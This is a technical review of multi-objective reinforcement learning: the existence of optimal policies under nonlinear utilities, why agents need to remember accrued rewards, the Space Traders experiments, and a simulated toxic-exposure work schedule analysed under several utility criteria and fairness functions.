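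Many researchers who study agents with several objectives assume only that more of each objective is better. This example shows that the assumption doesn't guarantee a best policy. Rodriguez-Soto proves that one exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that small changes in the value vector never make the utility jump. Under that condition, in any problem with finitely many states and actions, each starting state has at least one best policy that is stationary.

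The proof starts from the fact that a finite problem has a finite number of stationary policies that don't randomise. Their value vectors at a given state are points, and mixtures of the policies fill in the region between them. This gives a shape with flat sides, such as a line segment, a polygon or a polyhedron. Policies that depend on the time or on past events add no new points, because for each of them some stationary policy has the same value vector. The shape is bounded and includes its edges, so any continuous function on it reaches a highest value. In the example above, the shape is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The utility climbs towards (0, 1) but drops at that point, so it never reaches a highest value.

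Continuity is sufficient for a best policy to exist, but not necessary. If the bonus in the example started at x = 0.2 instead, and included that point, the function would still jump, but p = 0.2 would be the best policy, with a utility of 1.9.

The theorem covers one starting state at a time, and the best policies for different states may conflict. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with u = √(x² + 1) + y/20. The agent first earns (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). From the start, the possible totals are (3, 20), worth 4.16, and (4, 1), worth 4.17, so the agent should plan to take (3, 1). If it plans again after the first step and counts only the rewards still to come, (2, 20) is worth 3.24 and (3, 1) only 3.21, so it switches to (2, 20). Randomising doesn't help here, since each choice is strictly best when viewed from its own state. The agent switches because its second plan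 leaves out the reward it has already earned. The next section deals with memory of past rewards.

No such conflict occurs if the utility function is a weighted sum plus a constant, or any strictly increasing function of one. For example, cubing a weighted sum changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies at any state. Some other functions may also avoid the conflict in particular problems, but Rodriguez-Soto shows that being smooth and always increasing doesn't guarantee this.

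### Computing a policy for a concave utility

For a known problem and a concave utility function, a planner can search over how often the agent takes each action in each state, instead of searching over policies. These frequencies must be consistent with the transition probabilities, since the agent can't leave a state more often than it starts or arrives there. Each entry of the value vector is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so a utility function that is concave in the value vector is also concave in the frequencies. This makes the search much easier, because any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The planner then divides each action's frequency by the total for its state to get the policy's probabilities.

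For u = min(x, y), the planner can solve a linear program. It adds an unknown z, requires z to be no larger than either x or y, and maximises it. In the two-action problem, z can't exceed p or 1 − p, so z is largest at p = 0.5. Roijers and colleagues describe a linear program by Perny and Weng for the Chebyshev function. For the submarine and the Chebyshev function above, the best mixture seeks the 124 treasure on 55 per cent of runs and averages 68 treasure in 10.8 steps. It scores −0.76, slightly better than a mixture with even odds.

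An agent that doesn't know how its actions affect the state has to learn the frequencies as it acts. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) gives a method for problems with too many states to list in a table. The method assumes the utility is a concave function of the frequencies, a form that also covers aims such as imitating an expert or visiting as many different states as possible.

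No fixed reward for each action can represent such a utility, so Lin and colleagues use a *pseudo-reward* that changes with the policy. It measures how much the utility would rise if the agent took an action slightly more often. Suppose the utility in the two-action problem is log(x + 0.1) + log(y + 0.1), and the agent takes a₁ 80 per cent of the time. The pseudo-reward is 1/0.9 = 1.1 for a₁ and 1/0.3 = 3.3 for a₂, so the agent should shift towards a₂. If it takes each action half the time, both pseudo-rewards are 1.7 and it has no reason to shift.

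The method starts with a policy that chooses all actions equally often. In each round, it collects runs, estimates how the environment responds and how often the current policy takes each action, and computes the pseudo-rewards. It adds a bonus for rarely seen parts of the problem so that the agent explores them, then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value.

The final output is a mixture of all the policies along the way, each with equal probability. In an extreme case, an agent that always switched completely to the action with the higher pseudo-reward would alternate between a₁ and a₂ forever, but an even mixture of its policies would be the best policy. Concavity guarantees that the mixture is at least as good as its members are on average. A user who picks a single policy from the sequence instead of randomising has no such guarantee.

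Lin and colleagues also prove how many runs their method needs to come within a distance ε of the best utility. If it collects new runs for every adjustment, the number grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many runs. A second version reuses old runs, and the number grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance takes only four times as many, apart from an error that depends on the type of policy. Ordinary learning with a single reward has the same rate in similar problems, so a concave utility adds little difficulty in this respect.

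The guarantees don't cover every function in this section. They require a smooth utility, which excludes min and the Chebyshev function because both have corners, though a designer could replace the corners with a smooth approximation. They also require the utility to be a sum of separate terms, one for each time step. A concave function of the submarine's total treasure and total time generally can't be written this way, because how much one step adds to the utility depends on what happens in the others.

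## A fairness problem: why the agent must remember past rewards

Vamplew and Foale describe a problem with two steps and two objectives, which could stand for two people whom the agent should treat fairly. On the first step the agent receives a reward of either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability, whatever it does. On the second step it chooses between the same two rewards. The utility of a run is the smaller of the two objectives' totals, so a run that ends at (8, 0) has utility 0 and one that ends at (4, 4) has utility 4.

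An agent that remembers the first payment can choose the other one on the second step. Every run then ends at (4, 4), and the average utility is 4. An agent that sees only its current state cannot do this, because the second step looks the same after either payment. If it always chooses (4, 0), half its runs end at (8, 0) and half at (4, 4), for an average utility of 2. Randomising doesn't help, because an agent that chooses (4, 0) with probability p ends at (4, 4) with probability 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p, which is 0.5 for every p.

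The paper does not calculate the utility of the average return for this problem, but it is easy to find. If the memoryless agent chooses each payment half the time, the average payment per step is (2, 2). The average return is then (4, 4) and its utility is 4, as high as with memory. But half the runs end at (8, 0) or (0, 8), which is a poor result if each run has to be fair by itself.

The example also reveals a gap in a proof by Rodriguez-Soto. When an agent maximises the utility of the average and its utility function is continuous, there is always a best policy that needs no memory. Rodriguez-Soto extends this result to average utility by assuming that memoryless policies can produce every possible return. The fairness problem meets these conditions, since a memoryless agent can end at (8, 0), (4, 4) or (0, 8), and its utility function, the smaller of the two numbers, is continuous. But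 no memoryless policy has an average utility above 2, so the extension fails as stated. A memoryless agent can reach (4, 4) some of the time, but average utility depends on how often it does.

### Adding past rewards to the state

The usual remedy is to add the accrued reward to the ordinary state, forming an *augmented state*. The accrued reward is the sum of the reward vectors received so far in the run, discounted if the return is discounted. In the fairness problem, the state at the second step splits into two augmented states, one with accrued reward (4, 0) and one with (0, 4), so the agent can act differently in each. The agent does not need to store the whole history, because the utility depends only on the total reward.

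Most methods for a single reward don't need this. They rely on the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state under the best behaviour as

V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. A program can therefore work backwards from the end of a run, one step at a time, without asking how the agent reached each state. Past rewards would add the same amount to every option, so leaving them out cannot change which option is best.

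With a non-linear utility function, past rewards can change which option is best. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example in which utility is the product of the total rewards for two objectives, and the agent can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has earned nothing so far, (1, 1) is better, with a utility of 1 rather than 0. But if it has already earned (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), so (10, 0) is better, with a utility of 100 rather than 11.

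Peng and colleagues prove that a longer recursion gives the right answer. Let R be the accrued reward and t the number of steps left. Without discounting,

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ E[V(s′, R + r, t − 1)], with V(s, R, 0) = u(R).

This applies the utility function only once, to the final total. In the fairness problem, the value of the second step after (4, 0) is 4, the larger of u(8, 0) = 0 and u(4, 4) = 4. The value after (0, 4) is also 4, so the value at the start is 4.

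Vamplew and Foale note that an agent may not need to track the accrued reward in problems where it is always the same whenever the agent reaches a given state, such as problems without randomness and problems that give a reward only on the final step. But a problem without randomness can still require it if the agent can visit a state more than once. In another example from Peng and colleagues, a taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. At each step it can serve a passenger where it is, earning (1, 0) in A or (0, 1) in B, or drive to the other neighbourhood for no reward. To serve both neighbourhoods, it must serve A, drive to B and serve B, which requires two different actions in A. A memoryless taxi that chose between those actions by tossing a coin would serve both neighbourhoods only a quarter of the time.

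Another way to handle the accrued reward leaves the learning method itself almost unchanged. *AETDICE* replaces each reward vector by the utility it adds:

new reward = u(R + r) − u(R).

These differences add up to the utility of the final total, provided that a total of zero has utility zero. In the fairness problem, a balanced run gets a reward of 0 on the first step and 4 on the second. Ordinary single-reward methods can then maximise average utility, as long as the agent sees the augmented state. Earlier work gave the whole utility as one reward at the end of the run, which provides a learner with much less guidance along the way. The paper uses the denser rewards to learn from a fixed set of old records, and reports finding no earlier method that maximised average utility in this setting.

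### Rewards after deployment

An agent trained on a single reward no longer needs that reward after training, because it follows a fixed rule from states to actions. An agent with an augmented state still needs its rewards, because it uses them to update the accrued total. Vamplew and Foale point out that earlier work had overlooked this, even though augmented states were already widely used.

Rewards remain available after training in a video game or in online trading, but they may not for a robot. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids, using thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to measure how well the robots were doing. A robot with a single reward can leave this equipment in the laboratory, but one with an augmented state has to take it along. If a reward sensor then fails, the robot can no longer follow its policy, even if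 it can still observe its surroundings.

One possible substitute is a reward model, which predicts the reward vector from the state, the action and the next state. It should be easier to train than reward models that infer human preferences, because the true rewards are available during training. But it predicts average rewards, so in the fairness problem it would predict a first payment of (2, 2) every time. The agent has never seen that total in training, and whatever it does next, it will balance the true totals only half the time.

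Vamplew and Foale then add a safe option on the first step that leads to a total of (3, 3) on every run. If the agent will be able to see its rewards after training, the gamble is better, with an average utility of 4 against 3. If it won't, the gamble has an average utility of only 2, and the agent should take the safe option. The designer therefore has to know before training whether the agent will see its rewards afterwards. If it won't, Vamplew and Foale recommend training it on the predicted rewards. This works in their example because the predicted totals after the gamble are (6, 2) or (2, 6), and the agent correctly prefers (3, 3).

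Training on predicted rewards would not always work. If the second step also offered a reward of (2, 2), the predicted total would be (4, 4), so the agent would gamble and expect a utility of 4. The true total would be (6, 2) or (2, 6), with a utility of 2, which is worse than playing safe. It would be better to use the predictions only for the agent's memory and to score the training runs by the true rewards. Vamplew and Foale suggest adapting methods for agents that have extra information only during training, and these could account for the difference between predicted and true rewards.

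### Plans that reverse midway

Memory also matters when an agent reconsiders its plan. The reversal in the previous section came from using the utility of the average, but Rodriguez-Soto gives an example of one with average utility, where u = x² + y². The agent first earns (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4).

| Second reward | Utility of the total, planned from the start | Utility of the second reward alone |
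|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | 1² + 6² = 37 | 0² + 6² = 36 |
| (4, 4) | 5² + 4² = 41 | 4² + 4² = 32 |

At the start, the agent plans to take (4, 4), but if it judges the choice afresh at the second step, it prefers (0, 6). Rodriguez-Soto calls a policy contradictory if it is best from the starting state but later takes actions that look worse by the same utility function. Nearly all algorithms in the field optimise only from the start, so they would return such a policy without any warning. He argues that the designer should know about the conflict, and might then want to change the utility function.

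In this case, though, the utility function is fine. Adding back the (1, 0) the agent has already earned gives totals of (1, 6) and (5, 4), worth 37 and 41 as before, so the agent keeps to its plan. This works whenever the user maximises average utility over whole runs, because at every augmented state the agent compares the expected utility of the final total, the same quantity it used to make the plan. Ignoring past rewards would be right only for someone who starts to care at the second step, such as a new owner who takes over halfway.

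An agent that forgets past rewards can reverse its plan even with a single objective. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent receives a reward of 10 and then chooses between a certain 19 and a gamble that gives 30 or 10 with equal probability. The utility function rises by 1 per unit up to 10, by 19 per unit from 10 to 20, and by 10 per unit after that. If the agent counts the first 10, it prefers the gamble, which leads to a total of 40 or 20 and an average utility of 300, over the certain reward, which leads to a total of 29 and a utility of 290. If it ignores the first 10, it prefers the certain reward, with a utility of 181, over the gamble, which averages 155. A total of only 10 has very low utility, but an agent that already has 10 cannot end below 20, so the gamble is worth the risk.

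### Branches the agent did not take

Adding accrued reward to the state is a less reliable fix for the utility of the average. An agent that may randomise doesn't strictly need it under this criterion, as the previous section explained, although Mertens and colleagues say that the state has to include it under both criteria. An agent that may not randomise can still gain from it. In the fairness problem, always choosing (4, 0) gives an average return of (6, 2) and a utility of 2, while remembering the first payment gives a utility of 4. But when chance decides which states the agent reaches, even a perfect record of the present run can leave out information the agent needs.

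Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difficulty with an example from earlier work on planning by Bryce and others. An action that costs 1 leads to branch 1 with probability 0.2 and to branch 2 with probability 0.8. Each branch offers two plans:

| Branch | Plan | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
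| 1 | Thorough | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | Cheap | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Thorough | 30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Cheap | 0 | 0 |

The user wants the lowest average cost with an overall success rate of at least 0.6. The best policy is to use the cheap plan in branch 1 and the thorough plan in branch 2. Its success rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7, and its average cost is 27. An agent that reached branch 1 and considered only the options there would reject the cheap plan, because its success rate of 0.5 is below 0.6. The agent would choose the thorough plan instead, which would raise the average cost to 35.

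The right choice in branch 1 depends on what would have happened in branch 2. If the thorough plan there succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, the policy with the cheap plan in branch 1 would succeed on 58 per cent of runs, and the agent should switch to the thorough plan in both branches, even though nothing in branch 1, including the accrued cost of 1, would have changed.

Vamplew and colleagues built a test problem called Space Traders around this difficulty. A ship takes goods to another planet and returns with the payment. It can travel by a safe indirect route, by a direct route with pirates, or by an unreliable teleporter. The user wants the shortest average time, provided that at least 88 per cent of missions succeed.

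| Route | Success on the way out | Average time out | Success on the way back | Average time back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The best policy that doesn't randomise is to go out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds on 90 per cent of missions and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 on average. An agent that chooses step by step finds a slower policy. At the far planet, it takes the direct route back, which is faster than the indirect one and has a 90 per cent chance of success, above the 88 per cent target. Given that choice, only the indirect route out keeps the overall success rate above the target. The resulting policy also succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but it takes 19.9 on average. At the far planet, the agent ignores the missions that pirates ended on the way out, although they count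 towards the 12 per cent of failures that the user will accept.

Switching to average utility wouldn't help this user. Each mission either succeeds or fails, so a success target for every mission would force the ship to take the indirect route both ways, which takes 22. If the user accepts randomising, the ship can beat the 14.5 policy on both success rate and time. It would teleport out on 65 per cent of missions, take the indirect route out on the rest, and always return by the indirect route. This policy succeeds on 90.25 per cent of missions and takes 13.2 on average.

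### Twenty attempts at Space Traders

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tested several remedies on this problem. They started from Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error how much reward will follow each action in each state. Their version also tracked the expected reward so far. They ran each method twenty times, with 20,000 missions per run, first with a constant learning rate and then with one that fell steadily to zero. The falling rate kept a few lucky or unlucky missions late in training from changing the estimates much.

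| Method | Best policy found, constant rate | Best policy found, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with expected reward so far | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, with a reward of −1 for failure | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Adding estimates for missions that miss the current state | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choosing a whole policy before each mission | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The falling rate made the basic method settle on the same wrong policy, the one that takes 19.9, in all twenty attempts, so noise was not the main cause of its failure. Noise explains all the other three methods' failures on this problem. A small error can push a policy's estimated success rate across the 88 per cent line. In one attempt, a run of lucky missions briefly made the direct route both ways look best, although it succeeds only 81 per cent of the time.

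The perfect scores in the last column are weaker evidence about other problems. The penalty for failure works because an agent that has taken the direct route out arrives with an expected reward of −0.1, and so has a record of the missions that failed. When Ding and colleagues added a state that delayed the failures, the record disappeared and none of the twenty attempts found the best policy. When they swapped the travel times so that a different policy became best, the method with extra estimates also failed every time. It counted exploratory missions in its estimates as if they were part of the policy.

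Choosing a whole policy in advance avoids step-by-step decisions. This is practical in Space Traders, which has only nine policies, but a problem with three actions in each of ten states would have 59,049. Ding and colleagues suggest that methods that adjust the whole policy directly are more promising. The planner in the previous section, which searches over how often the agent takes each action, also avoids step-by-step decisions because it considers all branches at once.

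### Computing a policy for average utility

To maximize average utility, the agent only needs to consider the branch it is in, because each run contributes its own utility to the average. The obstacle is the number of augmented states, since discounted rewards can add up to almost any number. Peng and colleagues reduce this number by rounding each accrued reward down to the nearest point on a grid with spacing α. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), then applies the longer recursion backwards from the end of the run.

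With S states, A actions, T steps and d objectives, the computation grows as

S² × A × (T/α)ᵈ.

A search through all possible histories would grow exponentially with the length of the run. RAVI avoids that, but its computation still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, two objectives give about 10,000 combinations of accrued rewards and five give about ten billion. RAVI can process the combinations at each step in parallel, and Peng and colleagues found that one graphics processor was about 560 times as fast as a 16-core desktop processor.

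RAVI provably comes within any chosen distance ε of the best average utility if the grid is fine enough. The utility function has to be continuous, which excludes a hard target such as the 88 per cent above. Every step can add a rounding error, so longer runs need a finer grid. If the utility is the smaller of two totals and the user wants to be within 1 of the best over 100 steps, the guarantee requires a grid spacing of 0.005, or about 400 million combinations of the two totals.

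RAVI requires the transition probabilities and rewards as input. A second algorithm learns them first, by taking the action it has tried least in each state until it has enough data. With high probability, it finds a policy within ε of the best, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and exponentially with the number of objectives. The guarantees for both algorithms assume that an action in a given state always earns the same reward. A random reward, as in the fairness problem, would need a separate state for each amount.

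In the experiments, Peng and colleagues used a spacing of 1, far coarser than the guarantee requires. A taxi on a 15 × 15 grid had 100 steps to serve two to five queues of passengers, and each queue was one objective. They compared RAVI with four other methods, including equal weights, a policy that serves one queue after another, and a form of Q-learning that remembers past rewards. The table shows average utilities for two utility functions, where one is the geometric mean of the totals and the other is the smallest total.

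| Queues | Geometric mean: RAVI | Best other method | Smallest total: RAVI | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

RAVI was clearly better on the geometric mean, and on both functions with four or five queues. Equal weights scored zero throughout the table because at least one queue got no service. On the smallest total with two queues, however, RAVI lost to a policy that takes turns. An optimal policy could not have lost, so RAVI fell well short of the best there. The test problems contained no randomness, so they show the value of remembering what the taxi has done, but not the value of reacting to chance events.

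For problems with random rewards, *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) points to a method that simulates many complete runs and keeps a distribution of their utilities instead of one average per state. Like RAVI, it needs the utility function in advance.

### Comparing distributions when the utility is unknown

If the utility function is still unknown, a designer may want to discard policies that no reasonable user would choose. Comparing average returns can rule out a policy that a user would prefer if they care about single runs. Hayes and colleagues compare two lotteries. The first gives (−20, 1) or (20, 3) with equal probability, for an average of (0, 2). The second gives (0, 2) with probability 0.9 and (5, 2) with probability 0.1, for an average of (0.5, 2). The second has the better average, but someone who urgently needs at least 10 on the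 first objective should choose the first lottery.

Hayes and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions by *first-order stochastic dominance*. With one objective, X dominates Y if, for every threshold, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed it. Neither lottery above dominates the other on the first objective, because the first lottery is more likely to exceed 10 and the second is more likely to exceed −10, so both stay on the list. They use this idea to define a set of undominated policies and to build a learning algorithm that records the distribution of outcomes for each action. The algorithm found the right set in two test problems with a single repeated decision.

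With several objectives, Rodriguez-Soto says that X dominates Y if, for every pair of thresholds, X is no more likely than Y to have both amounts at or below their thresholds. He adds, citing earlier work, that every user whose utility always increases with each objective would then prefer X. The payments in the fairness problem provide a counterexample. Let X be (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and let Y be (0, 0) or (4, 4) with equal probability. X dominates Y, since X never gives low amounts of both objectives and Y does so half the time. But if utility is the smaller of the two amounts, X is worth 0 and Y averages 2. Adding a tenth of the sum makes utility always increase with each objective, and Y still has the higher average, 2.4 compared with 0.4.

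X ranks higher under the definition, which is based only on the chance of doing badly on both objectives. A test based on the chance of doing well on both would rank Y higher. The two tests are equivalent when there is one objective but can give opposite answers when there are two. A safer rule is to discard Y only if each of its outcomes can be paired with an equally likely outcome of X that is at least as good on every objective. No such pairing exists here, because neither (4, 0) nor (0, 4) is as good as (4, 4) on both.

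## A work schedule with toxic exposure: when the utility function is applied

In the fairness problem, utility depends only on the totals at the end of a run. A toxic substance can injure a worker in a day, over a month or over many years, so an employer may have reason to apply a utility function at more than one moment. Mertens and colleagues presented a small simulated problem of this kind at a workshop in August 2026. A company has three employees and three tasks. Each day an agent assigns one task to each employee, and a run lasts 30 days. Each employee's dose is a separate objective, which counts as a negative reward:

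dose = max(0, (1 − skill) × toxicity + noise).

The noise averages zero, and the calculations below leave it out. The daily doses are then:

| | Skill | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 0.75 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 | 0.60 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 | 0.20 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Toxic effects usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at low doses, then quickly, and then leveling off. An employee's daily utility is therefore 1/(1 + e^(0.5 × (dose − 25))), which is close to 1 well below a dose of 25, exactly 0.5 at 25, and close to 0 well above it. The monthly utility has the same shape but a threshold of 400 and a gentler slope (0.02 instead of 0.5). For each measure, the employer adds up the three employees' utilities, so the highest possible score is 3.

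Suppose each employee keeps the task with their own number all month. Their daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all below 25. But after 30 days the totals are 525, 300 and 240, and employee 1 is far over the monthly threshold.

### The day, the month and the long run

The utility of the average (SER) and average utility (ESR) both wait until the rewards of a run have added up. A third criterion applies the utility function to each step's reward vector and adds up the results:

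E[u(R₀) + γu(R₁) + γ²u(R₂) + …].

Mertens and colleagues use the term returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) for applying the utility function to each reward and then adding up the results. This suits harm that happens immediately. In their example, the risk of injury in a car crash rises steeply with the force of impact, and many light bumps don't add up to one heavy crash. In the work schedule, an employee who gets a dose of 20 on each of two days has daily utilities that add up to 1.85, compared with 1.00 for a dose of 40 on one day and none on the other. A function of the monthly total would give both schedules the same utility.

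RSR therefore matches acute exposure, which the US Environmental Protection Agency's *IRIS Glossary* defines as exposure for 24 hours or less. ESR matches sub-acute exposure because it applies the utility function to each month's total separately. For chronic exposure, Mertens and colleagues use SER, which applies the utility function to the average monthly total over many months. They leave out the sub-chronic range, up to about 90 days, but suggest that the total of three runs could represent it.

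When the utility function is a weighted sum, RSR, SER and ESR agree. If harm were proportional to dose and every employee counted equally, the fixed assignment would be best under all three, because it has the lowest total dose, 1,065 a month.

### Successor features

RSR is also the criterion behind successor features, a method for reusing what an agent has learned when its goal changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward at each step as a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w. The features φ describe what happens and the weights w describe how much it matters. One of their examples is an animal whose weights on food and water change as it gets hungry or thirsty. The successor features of a policy are the expected totals of the features,

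ψ = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …],

and the value of the policy is ψ · w. When the weights change, the agent can revalue all its old policies by multiplication, without further training.

For example, let the features be the daily utilities of the three employees. Over a month, the fixed assignment has ψ = (29.3, 30.0, 30.0). A schedule that always gives task 1 to employee 3, task 2 to employee 1 and task 3 to employee 2 has ψ = (30.0, 30.0, 0.0). With equal weights of 1, the fixed assignment scores higher, 89.3 to 60.0. If the employer put no weight on employee 3, the other schedule would score higher, 60.0 to 59.3.

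The agent can also combine old policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy, provided the value estimates are exact. It may still be worse than the best policy for the new weights. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, treat each feature as an objective, which makes ψ a value vector. They show that if the old policies form a convex coverage set, the combined policy is optimal for any new weights.

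A non-linear daily utility fits this framework easily as an extra feature. Mertens and colleagues say that ESR and SER in general do not fit, because the framework allows only weighted sums of the accumulated features. The step-by-step utility gains that *AETDICE* uses as rewards could serve as a feature, which would get around this limit for ESR. SER is harder to fit. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends a related method to non-linear objectives of this broader kind.

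### What the agents learned

Mertens and colleagues trained one agent for each criterion and a fourth for all three together. Each needed a different algorithm. For RSR, they turned the doses into daily utilities and used a deep Q-network, a standard method for a single reward. The ESR agent kept track of accrued doses and adjusted its policy according to the utility of whole months. For SER, they modified proximal policy optimisation, another standard method, to apply the utility function to its estimate of the average outcome. SER needs this change because the obvious way to estimate how a policy change affects the utility of an average is biased, as *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

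The fourth agent used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a population of policies and moves towards the ones that score best. Each policy's score was the product of the average daily utility, the average utility of the monthly totals and the utility of the average monthly total. Multiplying was meant to work like a logical "and", so that a schedule had to do well on every timescale.

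| Criterion | Schedule learned |
|---|---|
| RSR | Little switching; employees mostly keep the task that suits their skill |
| ESR | Switching that keeps all three near 400 a month, sometimes above the daily threshold |
| SER | Employees 1 and 2 rotate and stay below 400; employee 3 is sacrificed |
| All three multiplied | Some switching, but employee 3 does task 1 even more often than under SER |

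They ran each experiment with three random seeds and compared the doses over 50 simulated months. They conclude that the timescales have to be considered together. In their view, the sacrifice shows that the problem is too hard for three employees to solve safely, which an employer who looked only at ESR or RSR might miss.

### Checking the schedules by hand

The problem is small enough to test this without training anything. Dividing an employee's dose by (1 − skill) gives back the toxicity of the task. All three tasks get done every day, so these figures always add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the monthly doses, then

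4D₁ + 2.5D₂ + 1.25D₃ = 3,150.

With all three doses at 400, the left side would be only 3,100. So Mertens and colleagues are right that no schedule keeps everyone at or below the threshold, though equal doses would exceed it only slightly, at 406.

A rotation can give the employees almost equal doses. In the rotation below, employee 1 does task 1 on 21 days and employee 2 does it on the other nine. The sacrifice schedule is the one from the successor-feature example.

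| Schedule | Monthly doses | Average daily score | Monthly score | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assignment | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Rotation | 405, 408, 408 | 2.70 | 1.40 | 5.3 |
| Sacrifice | 188, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |

The fixed assignment has the highest daily score, which matches what the RSR agent learned. The rest of the table fits the learned schedules less well.

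ESR and SER use the same curve and threshold to score a month, so they could differ only if some months turned out very differently from others. But an employer can get almost exactly the average doses it wants in every month by rotating within the month, so only noise makes the two criteria differ. Under both, the sacrifice scores much higher than the rotation. The ESR agent's balanced schedule was therefore not the best one by its own criterion, and the difference between the ESR and SER agents probably comes from their algorithms.

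The fourth agent also seems to have missed a better schedule. Its product is 10.9 for the fixed assignment and 7.9 for the sacrifice, and noise lowers both figures without changing their order. The search may have got stuck. A schedule with seven days of the fixed assignment and 23 of the sacrifice, much like the one the agent learned, scores 8.3, slightly better than the pure sacrifice. Adding more days of the fixed assignment lowers the score, to 4.3 at 24 days, before it climbs to 10.9. A method that improves policies by small changes could easily stop at 8.3.

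The sacrifice also doesn't show that the problem is too hard. If the toxicity of task 1 fell from 70 to 68, the employer could keep all three employees just under 400. That schedule would score 1.52 a month, less than the sacrifice, which would still score 1.98.

### Protecting the worst-off employee

The sacrifice comes from adding up S-shaped utility curves. Far above the threshold, an employee's curve is nearly flat, so further doses barely reduce utility. Two employees with monthly doses of 500 each have a combined utility of 0.24. Moving 100 from one to the other, for doses of 400 and 600, raises it to 0.52. SER spreads the exposure as widely as possible only where everyone can stay well below the threshold, although Mertens and colleagues had expected it to do so generally.

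This breaks the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one should count as an improvement if it is smaller than the gap between them. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses the generalised Gini welfare function, which respects this principle. It sorts the objectives from worst to best and gives the largest weight to the worst. *FairDICE* (2025) uses a family of functions with a single parameter α, which sum x^(1−α)/(1−α) over the objectives, or log x when α is 1. At α = 0 this is a plain sum, at α = 1 it ranks options by the product of their objective values, and as α approaches infinity only the smallest value matters.

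Applied to the employees' three monthly utilities, these functions give:

| Function | Fixed assignment | Rotation | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 1.92 | 1.40 | 1.98 |
| Sum of square roots (ranks like α = 0.5) | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.99 |
| Product (ranks like α = 1) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Smallest | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Gini weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Gini weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.495 |

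The fourth agent's score multiplied the timescales but added up the employees. Multiplying over the employees as well would have ruled out the sacrifice.

The last row shows that a fairness function doesn't guarantee protection. The Gini function favors transfers that make its inputs more equal, but here those inputs are doses already transformed by the S-shaped curve. If the employer applied the function directly to the doses, the sacrifice would rank below the fixed assignment under any Gini weights, because its highest dose, the sum of its two highest doses and its total dose are all larger. The fixed assignment would come first with the milder weights, and the rotation would with the steeper ones. The choice between those two depends on how much extra exposure for employees 2 and 3 the employer would accept to reduce employee 1's exposure.

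### Limits on several timescales

The doses and limits alone, without the learned schedules, show why the timescales should be considered together. To keep a monthly dose under 400, employee 1 can do task 1 on at most 21 days, even with task 3 on all the others. On the remaining nine days, somebody else has to do task 1 and receives a dose of 28 or 56, above the daily threshold. So an employer who considers only the daily limit will overexpose employee 1 over the month, and correcting this will put someone else over the daily limit. Mertens and colleagues give radiotherapy as a real example of the same structure. Doctors divide the radiation into sessions to spare the surrounding organs, but the total has to be enough to kill the tumour.

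They call the lack of methods for such problems a critical gap, but in theory the gap is narrower. An agent that tracks accrued doses could receive a longer reward vector each day, containing the doses, the day's utility and the utility that the day adds to the monthly total. The three-way product can be calculated from the average of this vector, so the combined problem is an SER problem with more objectives. There is still no algorithm that solves it reliably, as the fourth agent's result suggests.

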